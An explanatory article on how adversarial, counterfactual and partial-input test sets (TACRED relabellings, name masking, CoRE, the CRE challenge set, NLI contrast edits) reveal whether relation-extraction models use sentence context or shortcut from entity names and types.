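# Adversarial and counterfactual test sets for checking whether language models use the context around a relation's arguments

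## The task, the shortcuts and the kinds of test

Relation extraction is the task of finding in text how people, organisations, places and dates are related, such as who founded a company, where someone was born or who employs whom. Researchers use it to fill databases with facts from news and web pages. By 2020 the best systems were pre-trained language models fine-tuned on labelled sentences, and they did well on the standard benchmarks. But a good score does not show how a model arrives at its predictions. A sentence with a person, a year and the word "born" in it is probably about a date of birth, so a model can guess that relation without working out whose birth it was. Adversarial and counterfactual test sets consist of sentences that researchers have selected or edited to make such guesses wrong. Most of the experiments date from 2019 to 2024 and test models that are small by 2026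 standards.

### The task

Nearly all systems turn relation extraction into relation classification. The model receives a sentence with two marked entities and must choose one relation from a fixed list, or the label "no relation". To process a whole document, a system first finds the entities and then runs the classifier on every candidate pair. Rosenman, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Exposing Shallow Heuristics of Relation Extraction Models with Challenge Data*, build some of their examples on a sentence much like this one:

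> Ed was born in York in 1561, the son of John.

The correct label for the same sentence depends on which two arguments are marked. It is date of birth for Ed and 1561, city of birth for Ed and York, and parent for Ed and John. For John and 1561 it is "no relation", because the sentence doesn't give John's date of birth.

The two marked entities, a subject and an object, are the *relation arguments*. "Argument" is used here in the grammatical sense, as in the arguments of a verb, not in the sense used in argument mining, where it means a reasoned case for a conclusion. The *context* is all the input text except the relation arguments. When Ed and 1561 are the relation arguments, the context includes "was born in", York and John.

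### TACRED

Most of this work is based on TACRED, a benchmark that Zhang, Zhong and colleagues at Stanford introduced in 2017 in *Position-aware Attention and Supervised Data Improve Slot Filling*. It has 106,264 examples, each with a marked subject and object and one of 42 labels. Forty-one of the labels are relations whose subject is a person or an organisation, and the other, "no relation", covers 79.5% of the examples.

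The text comes from TAC KBP, a yearly competition in building knowledge bases. Each year the organisers named 100 people and organisations, and the competing systems searched a large collection of documents for facts about them. Zhang and colleagues used two methods to gather sentences that mention these query entities. When a system had found a fact and a professional annotator had confirmed it, crowd workers located the sentence that states the fact and marked the two entities in it, which gave 10,691 annotations. For another 110,021, software paired a mention of a query entity with another mention in the same sentence, and crowd workers picked a label from the relations that fit the two entity types. The team used at most 300 sentences per query entity so that very common names such as Barack Obama would not dominate. They then removed duplicates and split the data by competition year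 into 68,124 training, 22,631 development and 15,509 test examples.

Nobody labelled every pair in every sentence. Rosenman and colleagues found more than one distinct label in only 3.46% of TACRED's sentences. They attribute this to a procedure that favoured pairs likely to be related, so that most "no relation" labels fell on sentences containing no relation of interest. If Ed's sentence were in TACRED, it would probably have a label for Ed and 1561 but none for John and 1561. Training on such data does little to discourage a model from detecting a birth without checking whose birth it was.

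### Precision, recall and F1

The usual score is F1, which combines two ratios:

$$P = \frac{\text{correct relation predictions}}{\text{all relation predictions}} \qquad R = \frac{\text{correct relation predictions}}{\text{all examples with a true relation}} \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

$P$ is precision and $R$ is recall. "No relation" does not count as a relation in either. TACRED scores pool the counts over all relations (micro-averaging), so frequent relations weigh more than rare ones. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and stays close to the lower of the two. Zhang and colleagues tested a system of hand-written patterns that had 86.9% precision and 23.2% recall. Its F1 was 36.6, while the ordinary average would have been 55.

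The usual scoring leaves out "no relation" because that label is correct for 12,184 of the 15,509 test examples. A program that always printed it would be right 78.6% of the time without ever extracting a fact. Under the usual scoring, that program has no correct relation predictions and gets an F1 of zero. *On Robustness and Bias Analysis of BERT-based Relation Extraction* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2020) reports TACRED scores for BERT, a pre-trained language model from 2018, of 67.5 without "no relation" and 87.7 with it.

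Under this convention, predicting a relation for a "no relation" example lowers precision, but a correct "no relation" prediction doesn't count toward precision or recall. The usual F1 therefore can't measure success on edits that change the correct answer to "no relation", so researchers report plain accuracy or include "no relation" in the score.

### The corrected labels

Zhang and colleagues checked 300 TACRED examples by hand and judged 93.3% of the labels correct. Later checks found more errors. In *TACRED Revisited*, Alt, Gabryszak and Hennig (2020) ran 49 models on the development and test sets and gave trained linguists every example that at least half of the models got wrong. The linguists changed 49.9% of the labels on the test examples they were given. In one case, the crowd label recorded a man as a resident of Havana because he was arrested at the city's airport. The average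 F1 of the 49 models rose from 62.1 to 70.1 on the revised test set.

Some of that rise probably comes from the selection of examples. The linguists mainly reviewed examples where the models disagreed with the labels, and they chose from a list that included the models' predictions but didn't show where each option came from. A wrong label that most models matched would usually have stayed in place. Such labels exist, since the linguists changed 8.9% of the test labels in a control group of examples that at least 39 models had got "right".

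Stoica, Platanios and Poczos (2021), in *Re-TACRED*, had the whole dataset relabelled by crowd workers who had earned a perfect score on a qualification test. The new labels differ from the old ones in 23.9% of sentences, and the F1 of three models rose by an average of 14.3 points when both training and testing used the new labels. Not all of this reflects corrected errors, because Stoica and colleagues also changed what several relations mean. "City of headquarters" became "city of branch", which covers any city where an organisation has an office. They also dropped sentences with unclear entity boundaries, and ended with 91,467 sentences, 40 relations and a "no relation" share of 63.2%. On only the relations whose definitions they left unchanged, SpanBERT, a variant of BERT, trained on the old labels, scored 75.0 against the old test labels and 78.9 against the new ones. This difference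 is probably closer to the effect of wrong test labels alone.

TACRED exists in three versions, and scores on them are not comparable. Stanford NLP, which distributes the dataset, advises users to consider the version from Alt and colleagues. Label errors also carry over into edited test sets, since editing a mislabelled sentence usually produces another mislabelled sentence.

### The shortcuts

A shortcut is a decision rule that scores well on a benchmark but does not perform the intended task. In relation classification, a model could base such a rule on the names of the relation arguments, their types, or a cue word somewhere in the sentence.

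If entity names recur in the training data, a classifier can learn to predict a relation from the names alone. Peng, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Context or Names?*, describe a BERT classifier that predicted "no relation" for a sentence about Bank of America's acquisition of Countrywide Financial. Bank of America had appeared in the training set only in "no relation" examples. The same classifier labeled a woman who "was born in Washington state" as a resident of the state. Washington had appeared in training only as a state of residence. Peng and colleagues suggest these training patterns as a possible cause of the two errors but do not prove it. The errors fit what researchers call *entity bias*, a tendency to predict a relation from the entity names regardless of the context.

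Entity types can help a model narrow the choice of relation even if it remembers nothing about the particular names. TACRED has two relations between a person and a date, date of birth and date of death, with 103 and 394 examples respectively. A model that had to pick one of them from types alone would do best to guess that Ed died in 1561. There is only one relation between a person and a religion, so a model is more likely to rely on types there. Rosenman and colleagues ran a classifier based on RoBERTa, a successor of BERT, on 21,284 Wikipedia sentences that contain both a person and a religion. It predicted that the person held the religion in 8,156 cases, and 42 of a random sample of 100 such predictions were wrong. Using types is reasonable, since a date of birth can't be a city, but it becomes a shortcut when a model uses them in place of the context. Peng and colleagues concluded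 that type information is most of what models get from names.

Li and colleagues give "airport" as an example of a cue word that may be enough to trigger the relation "place served by transport hub". In Ed's sentence, "born" indicates a birth relation but leaves open whether it is the date or the city. The types resolve this ambiguity, because "born" with a person and a date means date of birth. Rosenman and colleagues call this combination the event-plus-type heuristic and consider it particularly strong. It assigns date of birth correctly to Ed and 1561, but also assigns it incorrectly to John and 1561.

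Errors on an ordinary test set can't show how often models rely on shortcuts, because a shortcut sometimes gives the right label. Alt and colleagues had annotators sort 1,017 errors on the revised test examples, using the label that most of the 49 models predicted for each example. In 646 cases (63.6%), the models had missed a relation that the sentence states. In 134 (13.2%), they had predicted a relation that the sentence does state, but between other entities or in the wrong direction. Only 52 errors (5.1%) looked like predictions based on entity types with the context ignored. These shares exclude any correct labels that the models reached by a shortcut.

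### The edits

To expose a shortcut, a test needs inputs for which the shortcut gives the wrong label. Ed's sentence allows several such inputs. Bold type marks the relation arguments.

| Test | Input | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| Original | **Ed** was born in York in **1561**, the son of John. | date of birth |
| Remove the context | **Ed**, **1561** | impossible to tell |
| Remove the names | **[person]** was born in York in **[date]**, the son of John. | date of birth |
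| Ask about another pair | Ed was born in York in **1561**, the son of **John**. | no relation |
| Replace the names | **Tom** was born in York in **1742**, the son of John. | date of birth |
| Edit the context | **Ed** died in York in **1561**, the son of John. | date of death |

Partial-input tests remove part of the input and measure how far the rest suffices. If a model scores well on names alone, the dataset allows guessing from names, but this doesn't show whether a model given the full sentence guesses the same way. Another kind of test keeps the sentence unchanged and asks about a different pair in it, which catches the event-plus-type rule. The CRE challenge set (a collection of test examples aimed at one suspected shortcut) by Rosenman and colleagues works this way. It does not isolate the effect of the context, because the marked names change together with the correct label.

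Name replacement and context edits are easy to confuse, and interpreting most later results depends on distinguishing them. A model's prediction can be written as $f(n, c)$, where $n$ is the names and $c$ is the context. Name replacement compares $f(n, c)$ with $f(n', c)$. The correct label stays the same, so the prediction should too, and any change measures sensitivity to names. A context edit compares $f(n, c)$ with $f(n, c')$. The correct label changes, and the prediction should change to match. Only this comparison, with the names held fixed, measures sensitivity to context.

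How a model responds to replaced names doesn't show whether it uses the context, so the two need separate tests. Suppose a model adds up evidence and predicts date of birth when the total reaches 2.5. The words "was born" contribute 2 points and a familiar name contributes 1. Replacing the name with an unfamiliar one lowers the total to 2, and deleting "was born" lowers it to 1, so either change loses the prediction. This model fails the name-replacement test even though it uses the context. Passing that test doesn't show that a model uses the context either, because a model that relied only on entity types would pass whenever one person's name replaced another's. Li and colleagues ran both kinds of test on BERT, replacing names in one test set and masking the most informative words in another, and its score fell on both.

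Context edits can also miss a shortcut. Changing "was born" to "died" exposes a model that relies only on names or types, but a model that matches a cue word with types will still correctly predict date of death without connecting the death to Ed. Catching this shortcut requires an edit that keeps the cue word but attaches it to someone else, as in "Ed visited York in 1561 with John, who was born there". The correct label for Ed and 1561 is then "no relation".

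### Where label-changing edits come from

The method of changing a text just enough to change its label came into relation extraction from other tasks. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowd workers to turn negative film reviews into positive ones and the reverse, keeping the text coherent and making no unnecessary changes. A small neural network trained on the original reviews classified 79.3% of the originals correctly and 55.7% of the rewritten ones. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, had experts, usually the dataset's creators, make the edits, and only to test data. A *contrast set* is a group of such small edits around one test example, most of which change the correct label. They built contrast sets for ten datasets,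 including one about the order of events in time, where changing "once she was picked" to "before she was picked" reverses the order of two events without changing the words for either. On that dataset, the model's accuracy fell from 73.2% on the original test to 63.3% on the edited sentences, and it got every member of a contrast set right, including the original, in 40.6% of the sets. Gardner and colleagues describe adversarial examples as almost the reverse, because those edits change the model's prediction but not the correct label. By that division, name replacement is an adversarial test, and a context edit that changes the label belongs with the contrast sets.

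## Hiding the context or hiding the names

Peng and colleagues tested how much relation classifiers need the sentence by removing it from TACRED examples and seeing what the models still got right. They also tried the opposite, hiding the names and keeping the sentence. They trained and tested three models on five versions of the data. The usual version has the whole sentence with the two names marked. A second version replaces the names with entity types, so that Ed becomes "person" and 1561 becomes "date". The context-only version replaces them with just "subject" and "object". The last two versions drop the context and keep only the names or only the types.

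| Input (TACRED, F1) | CNN | BERT | MTB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence with names | 54.7 | 68.3 | 69.1 |
| Sentence with types | 59.1 | 68.6 | 69.6 |
| Context only | 44.1 | 57.0 | 58.1 |
| Names only | 43.4 | 46.6 | 43.3 |
| Types only | 29.5 | 27.7 | 30.4 |

The CNN is an older kind of neural network without BERT's pre-training. MTB ("matching the blanks") is BERT with extra pre-training to recognise whether two sentences mention the same pair of entities.

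BERT reached about two thirds of its full score of 68.3 when given only the names. Its context-only and names-only scores add up to far more than 68.3, so many examples can probably be solved from either the context or the names alone.

### What the names contribute

Replacing names with types did not lower BERT's performance. The version with types correctly classified 95.7% of the examples that the version with names got right, and it made the same error on 68.1% of the examples that the version with names got wrong. These results are the main evidence for the conclusion that the information models get from names is mostly type information.

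But names alone scored 19 points higher than types alone, so they must carry more information. A model that sees only types has to give the same answer for every pair of a person and a date, and for many type pairs the safest answer is "no relation", which adds nothing to the F1 score. Names allow finer guesses. Some of these depend on remembered training examples, as with Bank of America, but others are legitimate. For example, one TACRED sentence calls a boy both "Ruben" and "Ruben van Assouw". The names clearly refer to the same person, yet BERT predicted "no relation" when types replaced the names.

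Peng and colleagues also looked at the errors that BERT made with context only but not with the full input. They sampled 10% of them, set aside the mislabelled examples and sorted the rest by hand:

- In 42%, the sentence stated the relation clearly and the model missed it. One sentence described the insurer ALICO as a unit of American International Group.
- In 31%, even a person couldn't have told the relation without the names. The phrase "leader of the Baptist group" reveals a religion only if "Baptist" is visible.
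- In 27%, hiding the names made the sentence ambiguous. Someone "was transferred to Camp Hope, Iraq", but with "Iraq" hidden the place could be a country or a state.

In 58% of these cases, the model needed the names for a good reason. Types probably explain most of the other 42%, because the version with types had no names to remember and still got nearly all of the same examples right. Peng and colleagues suspected that the full-input model relied on shallow cues from the names in that 42% instead of understanding the sentence, which may be true of some of them.

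The balance between names and context also depends on the amount of training data. With 1% of TACRED's training set, BERT had an F1 score of 21.1 on full sentences, 22.0 on names alone and 16.7 on context alone, so adding the context to the names didn't help. With 10%, it scored 57.9 on full sentences and 43.3 on names alone. To teach BERT to use context before fine-tuning, Peng and colleagues pre-trained it to give similar internal representations to sentences whose entity pairs have the same relation in Wikidata, a public database of facts. During this pre-training, they masked each name with a probability of 70%. This raised the F1 on full sentences from 21.1 to 48.5 with 1% of the training data, but only from 68.3 to 69.5 with all of it.

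### Names-only scores on other datasets

How well a model can predict a relation from its arguments' names alone varies greatly by dataset. In *Rethinking the Role of Entity Type in Relation Classification*, Dai, Karimi and Wan (2023) trained RoBERTa-large on six datasets.

| Dataset | Text | Types only | Names only | Full sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDI 2013 | biomedical papers on drug interactions | 4.2 | 13.8 | 84.2 |
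| TACRED | news and web | 33.1 | 47.2 | 70.2 |
| i2b2-2010 | clinical notes | 48.1 | 63.9 | 80.4 |
| Re-TACRED | news and web, relabelled | 56.2 | 65.8 | 90.5 |
| SciERC | computer science papers | 61.5 | 67.9 | 88.8 |
| RadGraph | radiology reports | 74.2 | 92.8 | 93.8 |

On RadGraph, adding the text of the report raises the score by only one point over the two marked terms alone, so a score of 93 there is almost no evidence about whether a classifier uses context. On DDI 2013, the two drug names give very little information about whether and how a sentence describes an interaction, so a score of 84 must come largely from the sentence. On TACRED, RoBERTa-large's names-only score is within a point of BERT's, even though RoBERTa-large is a bigger and stronger model, as one would expect if the score mainly reflects the dataset.

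Dai and colleagues also ran the full-input model on the 4,470 TACRED test examples whose entities never occur in the training set. The model can't use names remembered from training on these examples, yet its F1 was 74.6, higher than on the whole test set. The comparison is rough because these examples may be easier for other reasons, but it suggests that the model doesn't get most of its score by remembering names.

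### CoRE: masking the context at test time

All the scores so far come from models trained separately on each kind of input, so the names-only BERT could use names in ways that the full-input BERT never learned. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Should We Rely on Entity Mentions for Relation Extraction?*, tried to test the full-input model itself. Their method, CoRE, estimates what a trained classifier would predict from the names and subtracts that from its prediction.

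They start from a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. Its three nodes are the input text $X$, the marked entities $E$ and the predicted relation $Y$. An arrow runs from $X$ to $E$, because the names come from the text, and both $X$ and $E$ have arrows to $Y$. Entity bias is the direct influence of $E$ on $Y$.

To isolate this influence, Wang and colleagues replace every word except the two names with a mask and run the trained classifier again. This intervention sets $X$ to a masked version $\bar{x}$ but holds $E$ at its original value $e$. The output, $Y_{\bar{x},e}$, is a list of scores, one for each relation. They then mask the names as well. The output for this empty input, $Y_{\bar{x}}$, shows which labels the model scores highest when it has no information, for example because they were frequent in training.

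To diagnose entity bias, Wang and colleagues compared the names-only output with the prediction from the full sentence. Hit@1 is the share of test examples in which the same relation ranks first in both. They computed it for IRE, a classifier based on RoBERTa, on examples where it had predicted a person's job title, employer or origin from the full sentence. Hit@1 was above 50% for these relations, and the full-sentence prediction was among the top two names-only relations in more than 80% of cases. They concluded that the model relies on entity bias in many instances.

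### Subtracting the names-only output

The correction is a weighted subtraction:

$$\text{corrected score} = \text{full-sentence score} - \lambda_1 \times \text{names-only score} - \lambda_2 \times \text{empty-input score}$$

The full-sentence score comes from the classifier's ordinary output, $Y_x$. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are the same for all examples in a dataset. Wang and colleagues tried values from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.1 and kept the pair with the best F1 on the validation set.

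Suppose the sentence is "Ed teaches at York University" and its relation arguments are Ed and York University. The scores below are invented, with $\lambda_1 = 0.5$ and $\lambda_2 = 0.2$.

| Output | school attended | employer | no relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full sentence, $Y_x$ | 4.0 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| Names only, $Y_{\bar{x},e}$ | 3.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Everything masked, $Y_{\bar{x}}$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
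| Corrected | 2.4 | 2.9 | 0.4 |

The classifier first predicts that Ed attended the university. Most of the score for "school attended" comes from the names, since a person paired with a university suggests a student. The corrected score is $4.0 - 0.5 \times 3.0 - 0.2 \times 0.5 = 2.4$, and "employer" now has the highest score, 2.9.

Subtracting too much can make the method reject a correct relation. For example, the sentence "Ed studied at York University" might have full-sentence scores of 5.0 for "school attended", 2.0 for "employer" and 1.0 for "no relation". With $\lambda_1 = 0.5$, "school attended" still wins, with 3.4 against 1.4 for "employer". With $\lambda_1 = 2$, it falls to −1.1, below "employer" at −0.1, because the names also suggested the correct relation.

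On TACRED, CoRE raised the macro-F1 of LUKE, a language model pre-trained with special attention to entities, from 58.8 to 61.7. Macro-F1 averages the F1 of the individual relations, so rare relations count as much as frequent ones. LUKE's micro-averaged F1, the usual metric, rose from 72.7 to 74.6. CoRE also raised IRE's macro-F1 from 63.1 to 64.4. Hiding the names lowered LUKE's macro-F1 to 57.9, so correcting for names worked better than removing them.

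In addition to masking, CoRE uses entity types to rule out impossible relations. Wang and colleagues did not test this step separately. Without the names-only subtraction, LUKE's gain shrank from 2.9 points to 0.7, which suggests that the subtraction accounts for most of the gain, provided the type rule stayed in place for that comparison.

Their most striking result needs more caution, because some of the gain comes from how the test examples were chosen. They kept only the TACRED test examples whose correct label differs from the names-only prediction, and on these CoRE raised LUKE from 51.9 to 69.3 and IRE from 56.4 to 73.6. In all of these examples, the top names-only label is wrong, and CoRE lowers the score of that same label. The filter also removes every example in which the names-only prediction is correct, where subtraction can make a correct prediction wrong. A fairer test would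 choose its examples without using the names-only output, as name replacement does.

### Why masked text is a poor witness

Training a model on partial input and masking a trained model's input measure different things. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) describes the first procedure in four steps. Researchers choose a part of the input, cut every training and test example down to that part, train a new model from scratch and test it on the reduced test set. Because the new model was trained on the reduced input, its score measures how well that part alone predicts the dataset's labels. In argument mining, for instance, researchers have trained models on only the warrant, the assumption that links a reason to a claim.

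Masking at test time examines the right model but gives it text unlike anything in its fine-tuning data. An average TACRED sentence has 36 tokens (words or pieces of words) and an average entity has fewer than two, so CoRE masks more than 30 of the 36. In *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) reject this approach as a measure of reliance because nobody can tell whether the output reflects the model's ordinary use of the remaining words or its reaction to a strange input.

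*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) illustrates the problem with an example. Suppose someone fine-tunes BERT to classify single words as positive or negative and then masks the word. Every input is now the same mask, which never occurred in the fine-tuning data, so the model's answer depends largely on chance factors such as its random starting weights.

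Hase and colleagues measured how much the method of removing tokens affects accuracy. They trained BERT and RoBERTa on two text classification datasets, ten times each with different random seeds, and removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens from the test inputs in five different ways. On short film-review sentences, BERT's accuracy was up to 10.45 points lower when they replaced tokens with zeros than when they used BERT's own mask token. The same words were missing in both cases, so lost information can't explain the difference. When they also trained the models on copies of the training inputs with most tokens removed, accuracy on the reduced test inputs rose by as much as 22.9 points, and the differences between methods almost disappeared. Accuracy on ordinary inputs fell by an average of 0.7 points. *Robust Infidelity* (2023) reports that masking just two important words in a short text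 can move BERT's internal representation far from those of its training examples.

CoRE can still improve F1 despite these points. Its weights come from validation data, so subtracting the names-only output can help regardless of what that output means. But these points do make Hit@1 a weaker measure of what the classifier does with a normal sentence.

### When names and sentence agree

Hit@1 would be hard to interpret even if masked text were perfectly familiar to the model. One classifier might always follow the names and ignore the sentence, while another follows the sentence whenever there is one and guesses from the names only when it is missing. If every sentence in a test set stated the relation the names suggest, neither classifier's answers would change when the context is removed. Both would have a Hit@1 of 100%, although the second never used the names to decide on a full input.

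Such sentences are common, since otherwise a names-only model couldn't score 46.6 on TACRED. If $f(n, c)$ is a classifier's output for names $n$ and context $c$, Hit@1 compares $f(n, c)$ with $f(n, \text{masks})$. The two classifiers differ only on $f(n, c')$, where the new context $c'$ contradicts what the names suggest.

Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) ran this comparison in natural language inference (NLI) in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. An NLI model takes a premise and a hypothesis and predicts whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). The premise serves as the context. Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses for SNLI, a large NLI dataset, and their habits left clues to the label. A RoBERTa model trained on hypotheses alone labeled 70% of the test examples correctly,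 compared with 91% for one trained on the full input.

Srikanth and Rudinger picked test examples that a hypothesis-only RoBERTa or a simple word-counting model had labelled correctly, because these were the most likely to contain clues. They then rewrote each premise by hand to change the correct label, without changing the hypothesis. In one example, the hypothesis says that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert. The original premise contradicts this, because she is walking the ox in a green field. In the edited premise, the ox carries her through the Sahara, which makes the hypothesis true. One author edited 50 examples for each of the six possible label changes, and the other labelled the results without seeing the intended answers. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.78 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

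| Original label | Label after the edit | Accuracy of full-input RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| entailment | neutral | 76% |
| entailment | contradiction | 76% |
| neutral | entailment | 42% |
| neutral | contradiction | 78% |
| contradiction | entailment | 90% |
| contradiction | neutral | 78% |

The average is 73%. A model that ignored the premise would give the same label before and after the edit, so it could be right on only one of the two versions. If it scored 91% on the originals, it could score at most about 9% on the edits. Accuracy was about 75% on another 300 edits, made to a related dataset in which a new fact makes a hypothesis more or less likely. Even with the full input, the word-counting model got only 16% of the SNLI edits and 24.3% of the others correct, so the edits hadn't introduced easy new clues.

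The full-input model clearly used the premise, even though its training data had strong clues in the hypothesis. The paper's title somewhat overstates the results, though. When an edit turned a neutral example into an entailment, the model was wrong more than half the time, and it often kept predicting "neutral". The experiment also covers only one small model and two closely related datasets.

### How far this holds for other models

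Elazar and colleagues tested more models and got more mixed results. They replaced each premise with one from another example chosen at random, which almost always makes "neutral" the correct label, and counted how often a model changed its original answer of entailment or contradiction. Fine-tuned models did so in 97% to 100% of cases on RTE, a small NLI dataset, but in 46.9% to 81.8% on MNLI, a larger one. On MNLI, then, some models kept their answer about half the time when the premise was unrelated to the hypothesis.

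Partial-input scores did not predict these results well. Full-input models nearly always changed their answers after the swap on datasets where models trained on part of the input did little better than always guessing the most common label. Results varied on datasets where partial-input models did well. In reading comprehension, partial-input models beat the baseline by 32 to 71 points, but full-input models still changed their answers more than 95% of the time. On MNLI, the gap was smaller, at 20 to 30 points, yet full-input models changed their answers much less often. A random premise is also an easy test, because a model could pass it just by checking whether the two sentences share words.

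Large language models can often answer multiple-choice questions from the options alone, without the question. Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, built 820 test questions in pairs. Both questions in a pair have the same two options but different correct answers, so a model that uses only the options can do no better than chance. Twelve models, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Mistral, ranked nearly the same on these questions as on the original ones (a rank correlation of about 0.9), so it is unlikely that any of them ranked high by relying on the options alone. All twelve could still have relied on the options to a similar degree, since that would not change the ranking.

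A model that succeeds on partial input may be reasoning rather than exploiting superficial cues. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 newer models only the answer options. GPT-5 picked the right one for 55.7% of a set of school science questions, most of which have four options. The researchers read 180 written reasoning traces from three of the models. Some traces relied on superficial cues, such as choosing the "messiest" number, but many recalled relevant facts or tried to work out the missing question. When a model guessed the question, its guess matched the real one in 83% of the cases it answered correctly and 9% of those it answered wrongly. Written reasoning is imperfect evidence of how a model reached its answer, as Balepur and colleagues acknowledge. Still, a names-only score from a model of this kind could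 reflect a sensible inference about what a sentence with those two names probably says.

*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) studies language models that judge where an AI agent's work went wrong. It repeats that a model's success when given only part of the input shows that a cue exists, but not that other models use it. Its own test moves one cue in the record of the agent's work and leaves the error where it was.

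### Shortcuts that neither half reveals

A low partial-input score can mislead too, because a dataset can be flawed even if nobody can solve it from half of the input. Feng and colleagues built two datasets that show this. For the first, they made three copies of every SNLI example, gave each copy a different label and replaced the premise with the name of that label. A hypothesis-only model can't beat chance on this dataset, because it gets identical inputs with three different labels, but a full-input model can copy the answer from the premise.

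A premise-only model would expose that trick at once, so the second dataset splits the answer between the two halves. Feng and colleagues added one code word to the premise and another to the hypothesis:

| Premise code | Hypothesis code B | Hypothesis code D | Hypothesis code F |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| C | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| E | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

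Each row and each column contains every label once. Neither code word alone gives any information about the label, but together they determine it. A full-input model can get a perfect score from the codes without understanding either sentence.

Real data contain weaker patterns of this kind. On the original SNLI, a hypothesis-only BERT scored 70.1% and a full-input BERT 88.28%. When Feng and colleagues also gave the hypothesis-only model the last noun of the premise, its accuracy rose to 74.6%. With that word, it solved 15% of the "hard" examples, those for which the hypothesis alone had not been enough. In one of them, the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying" and the extra word is "camera". The model correctly answered "contradiction", and the most similar training examples included several in which a child smiles at a camera and the hypothesis says that the child is crying. The answer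 has some basis, since people tend to smile at cameras, but the model had no information about what the boy in the premise was doing.

The event-plus-type rule in TACRED is a similar combination. A names-only input lacks the cue word and a context-only input hides the date, so neither score measures how much a full-input model relies on the two together.

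## Asking about a different pair in the same sentence

Rosenman and colleagues could test the event-plus-type heuristic without editing sentences, because many ordinary sentences mention several people or dates. They collected such sentences in CRE ("challenging relation extraction").

### The heuristics as formulas

Rosenman and colleagues treat relation classification as a series of yes-or-no decisions. For a sentence $s$, relation arguments $e_1$ and $e_2$, and a relation $r$, the model must decide whether $s$ states that $r$ holds between $e_1$ and $e_2$:

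$$(s, e_1, e_2, r) \mapsto \{0, 1\}$$

Each heuristic makes this decision with less information.

| Heuristic | Input it uses | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Event | $(s, r)$ | Does the sentence state $r$ for anyone? |
| Type | $(\text{type}(e_1), \text{type}(e_2), r)$ | Could entities of these types have relation $r$? |
| Event-plus-type | both of the above | Are both answers yes? |

The event-plus-type heuristic doesn't check whether the marked entities are the ones involved in the event, so it gives the same answer for every pair of entities with suitable types in a sentence. In one CRE sentence, a man called Loomis is married to Hilary Mills, a biographer of Norman Mailer. The three people form six ordered pairs, and the heuristic labels all six as spouses, although only the two that pair Loomis with Mills are correct.

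### Why TACRED rewards the combination

TACRED rarely includes an unrelated pair from a sentence that states a relation, so "does the sentence state $r$?" and "does $r$ hold between these two entities?" nearly always have the same answer in the training data. A model can therefore do well by learning to answer only the first question, which is easier. It could learn the difference from sentences with several annotated pairs, but only 17.2% of TACRED's sentences have more than one, and the pairs in those sentences usually share a label.

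TACRED's test set has the same gap, so testing on it doesn't reveal the problem. Alt and colleagues checked whether four models made more errors when the sentence contained another entity of the same type as one of the relation's arguments. The error rates were close to those on the whole test set. An extra person in a sentence causes few additional errors if the test set rarely includes a pair with that person.

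Rosenman and colleagues expect the same weakness in any dataset built this way. They recommend labeling every relevant pair in each test sentence or, if that costs too much, at least all pairs with the same entity types as an annotated pair.

### How the sentences were chosen

Rosenman and colleagues built CRE in three steps:

1. They fine-tuned SpanBERT on TACRED and ran it over more than 10 million sentences from English Wikipedia. These predictions served as noisy labels.
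2. They looked for sentences in which SpanBERT had assigned the same relation to at least two pairs of suitable types. At least one of the two predictions was probably wrong, and since SpanBERT is a fairly strong model, one was probably right. From these sentences they drew 100 at random for each of 30 relations.
3. Two of the researchers went through the candidate pairs in each sentence and decided by hand whether the predicted relation held. They found yes-or-no decisions faster and more accurate than choosing among all the TACRED labels.

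CRE has 3,000 sentences and 10,844 pairs. The relation holds for 4,819 of the pairs (the true pairs) and not for the other 6,025 (the false pairs). 57% of the sentences have at least one of each. The pairs in a sentence usually share an argument, as (Ed, 1561) and (John, 1561) share the date. Because the sentences come from Wikipedia unchanged, a model's errors can't be caused by strange text, as they can be with masking.

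### Accuracy on true and false pairs

Rosenman and colleagues tested four relation classifiers trained on TACRED and three question-answering models that were not. KnowBERT is a version of BERT with added information from knowledge bases, and ALBERT is another successor of BERT. The last two rows show the scores a program would get by always giving the same answer.

| Model | True pairs | False pairs | All pairs |
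|---|---|---|---|
| SpanBERT classifier | 89.7 | 42.5 | 63.5 |
| BERT classifier | 70.0 | 64.8 | 67.1 |
| KnowBERT classifier | 84.2 | 62.9 | 72.4 |
| RoBERTa classifier | 82.9 | 65.3 | 73.1 |
| SpanBERT question answering | 71.5 | 78.7 | 75.5 |
| BERT question answering | 62.9 | 70.9 | 67.4 |
| ALBERT question answering | 71.5 | 78.8 | 75.3 |
| Always yes | 100 | 0 | 44.4 |
| Always no | 0 | 100 | 55.6 |

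All four classifiers do better on true pairs than on false ones, as expected of models that use the event-plus-type heuristic. SpanBERT's overall accuracy is only 8 points higher than it would be if it always answered no.

Some sentences don't state the relation in question, so the heuristic is not the same as always answering yes. One says that a university has 400 beds in an apartment complex, and SpanBERT took 400 for the number of the organisation's members. The 100 sentences for that relation contain only 41 true pairs, so at least 59 of the sentences have none. A model could correctly reject every pair in such a sentence just by noticing that the relation is absent. A perfect version of the heuristic would therefore score somewhat more than 44.4%, and the classifiers may exceed that level partly because they recognise events better, without linking those events to entities.

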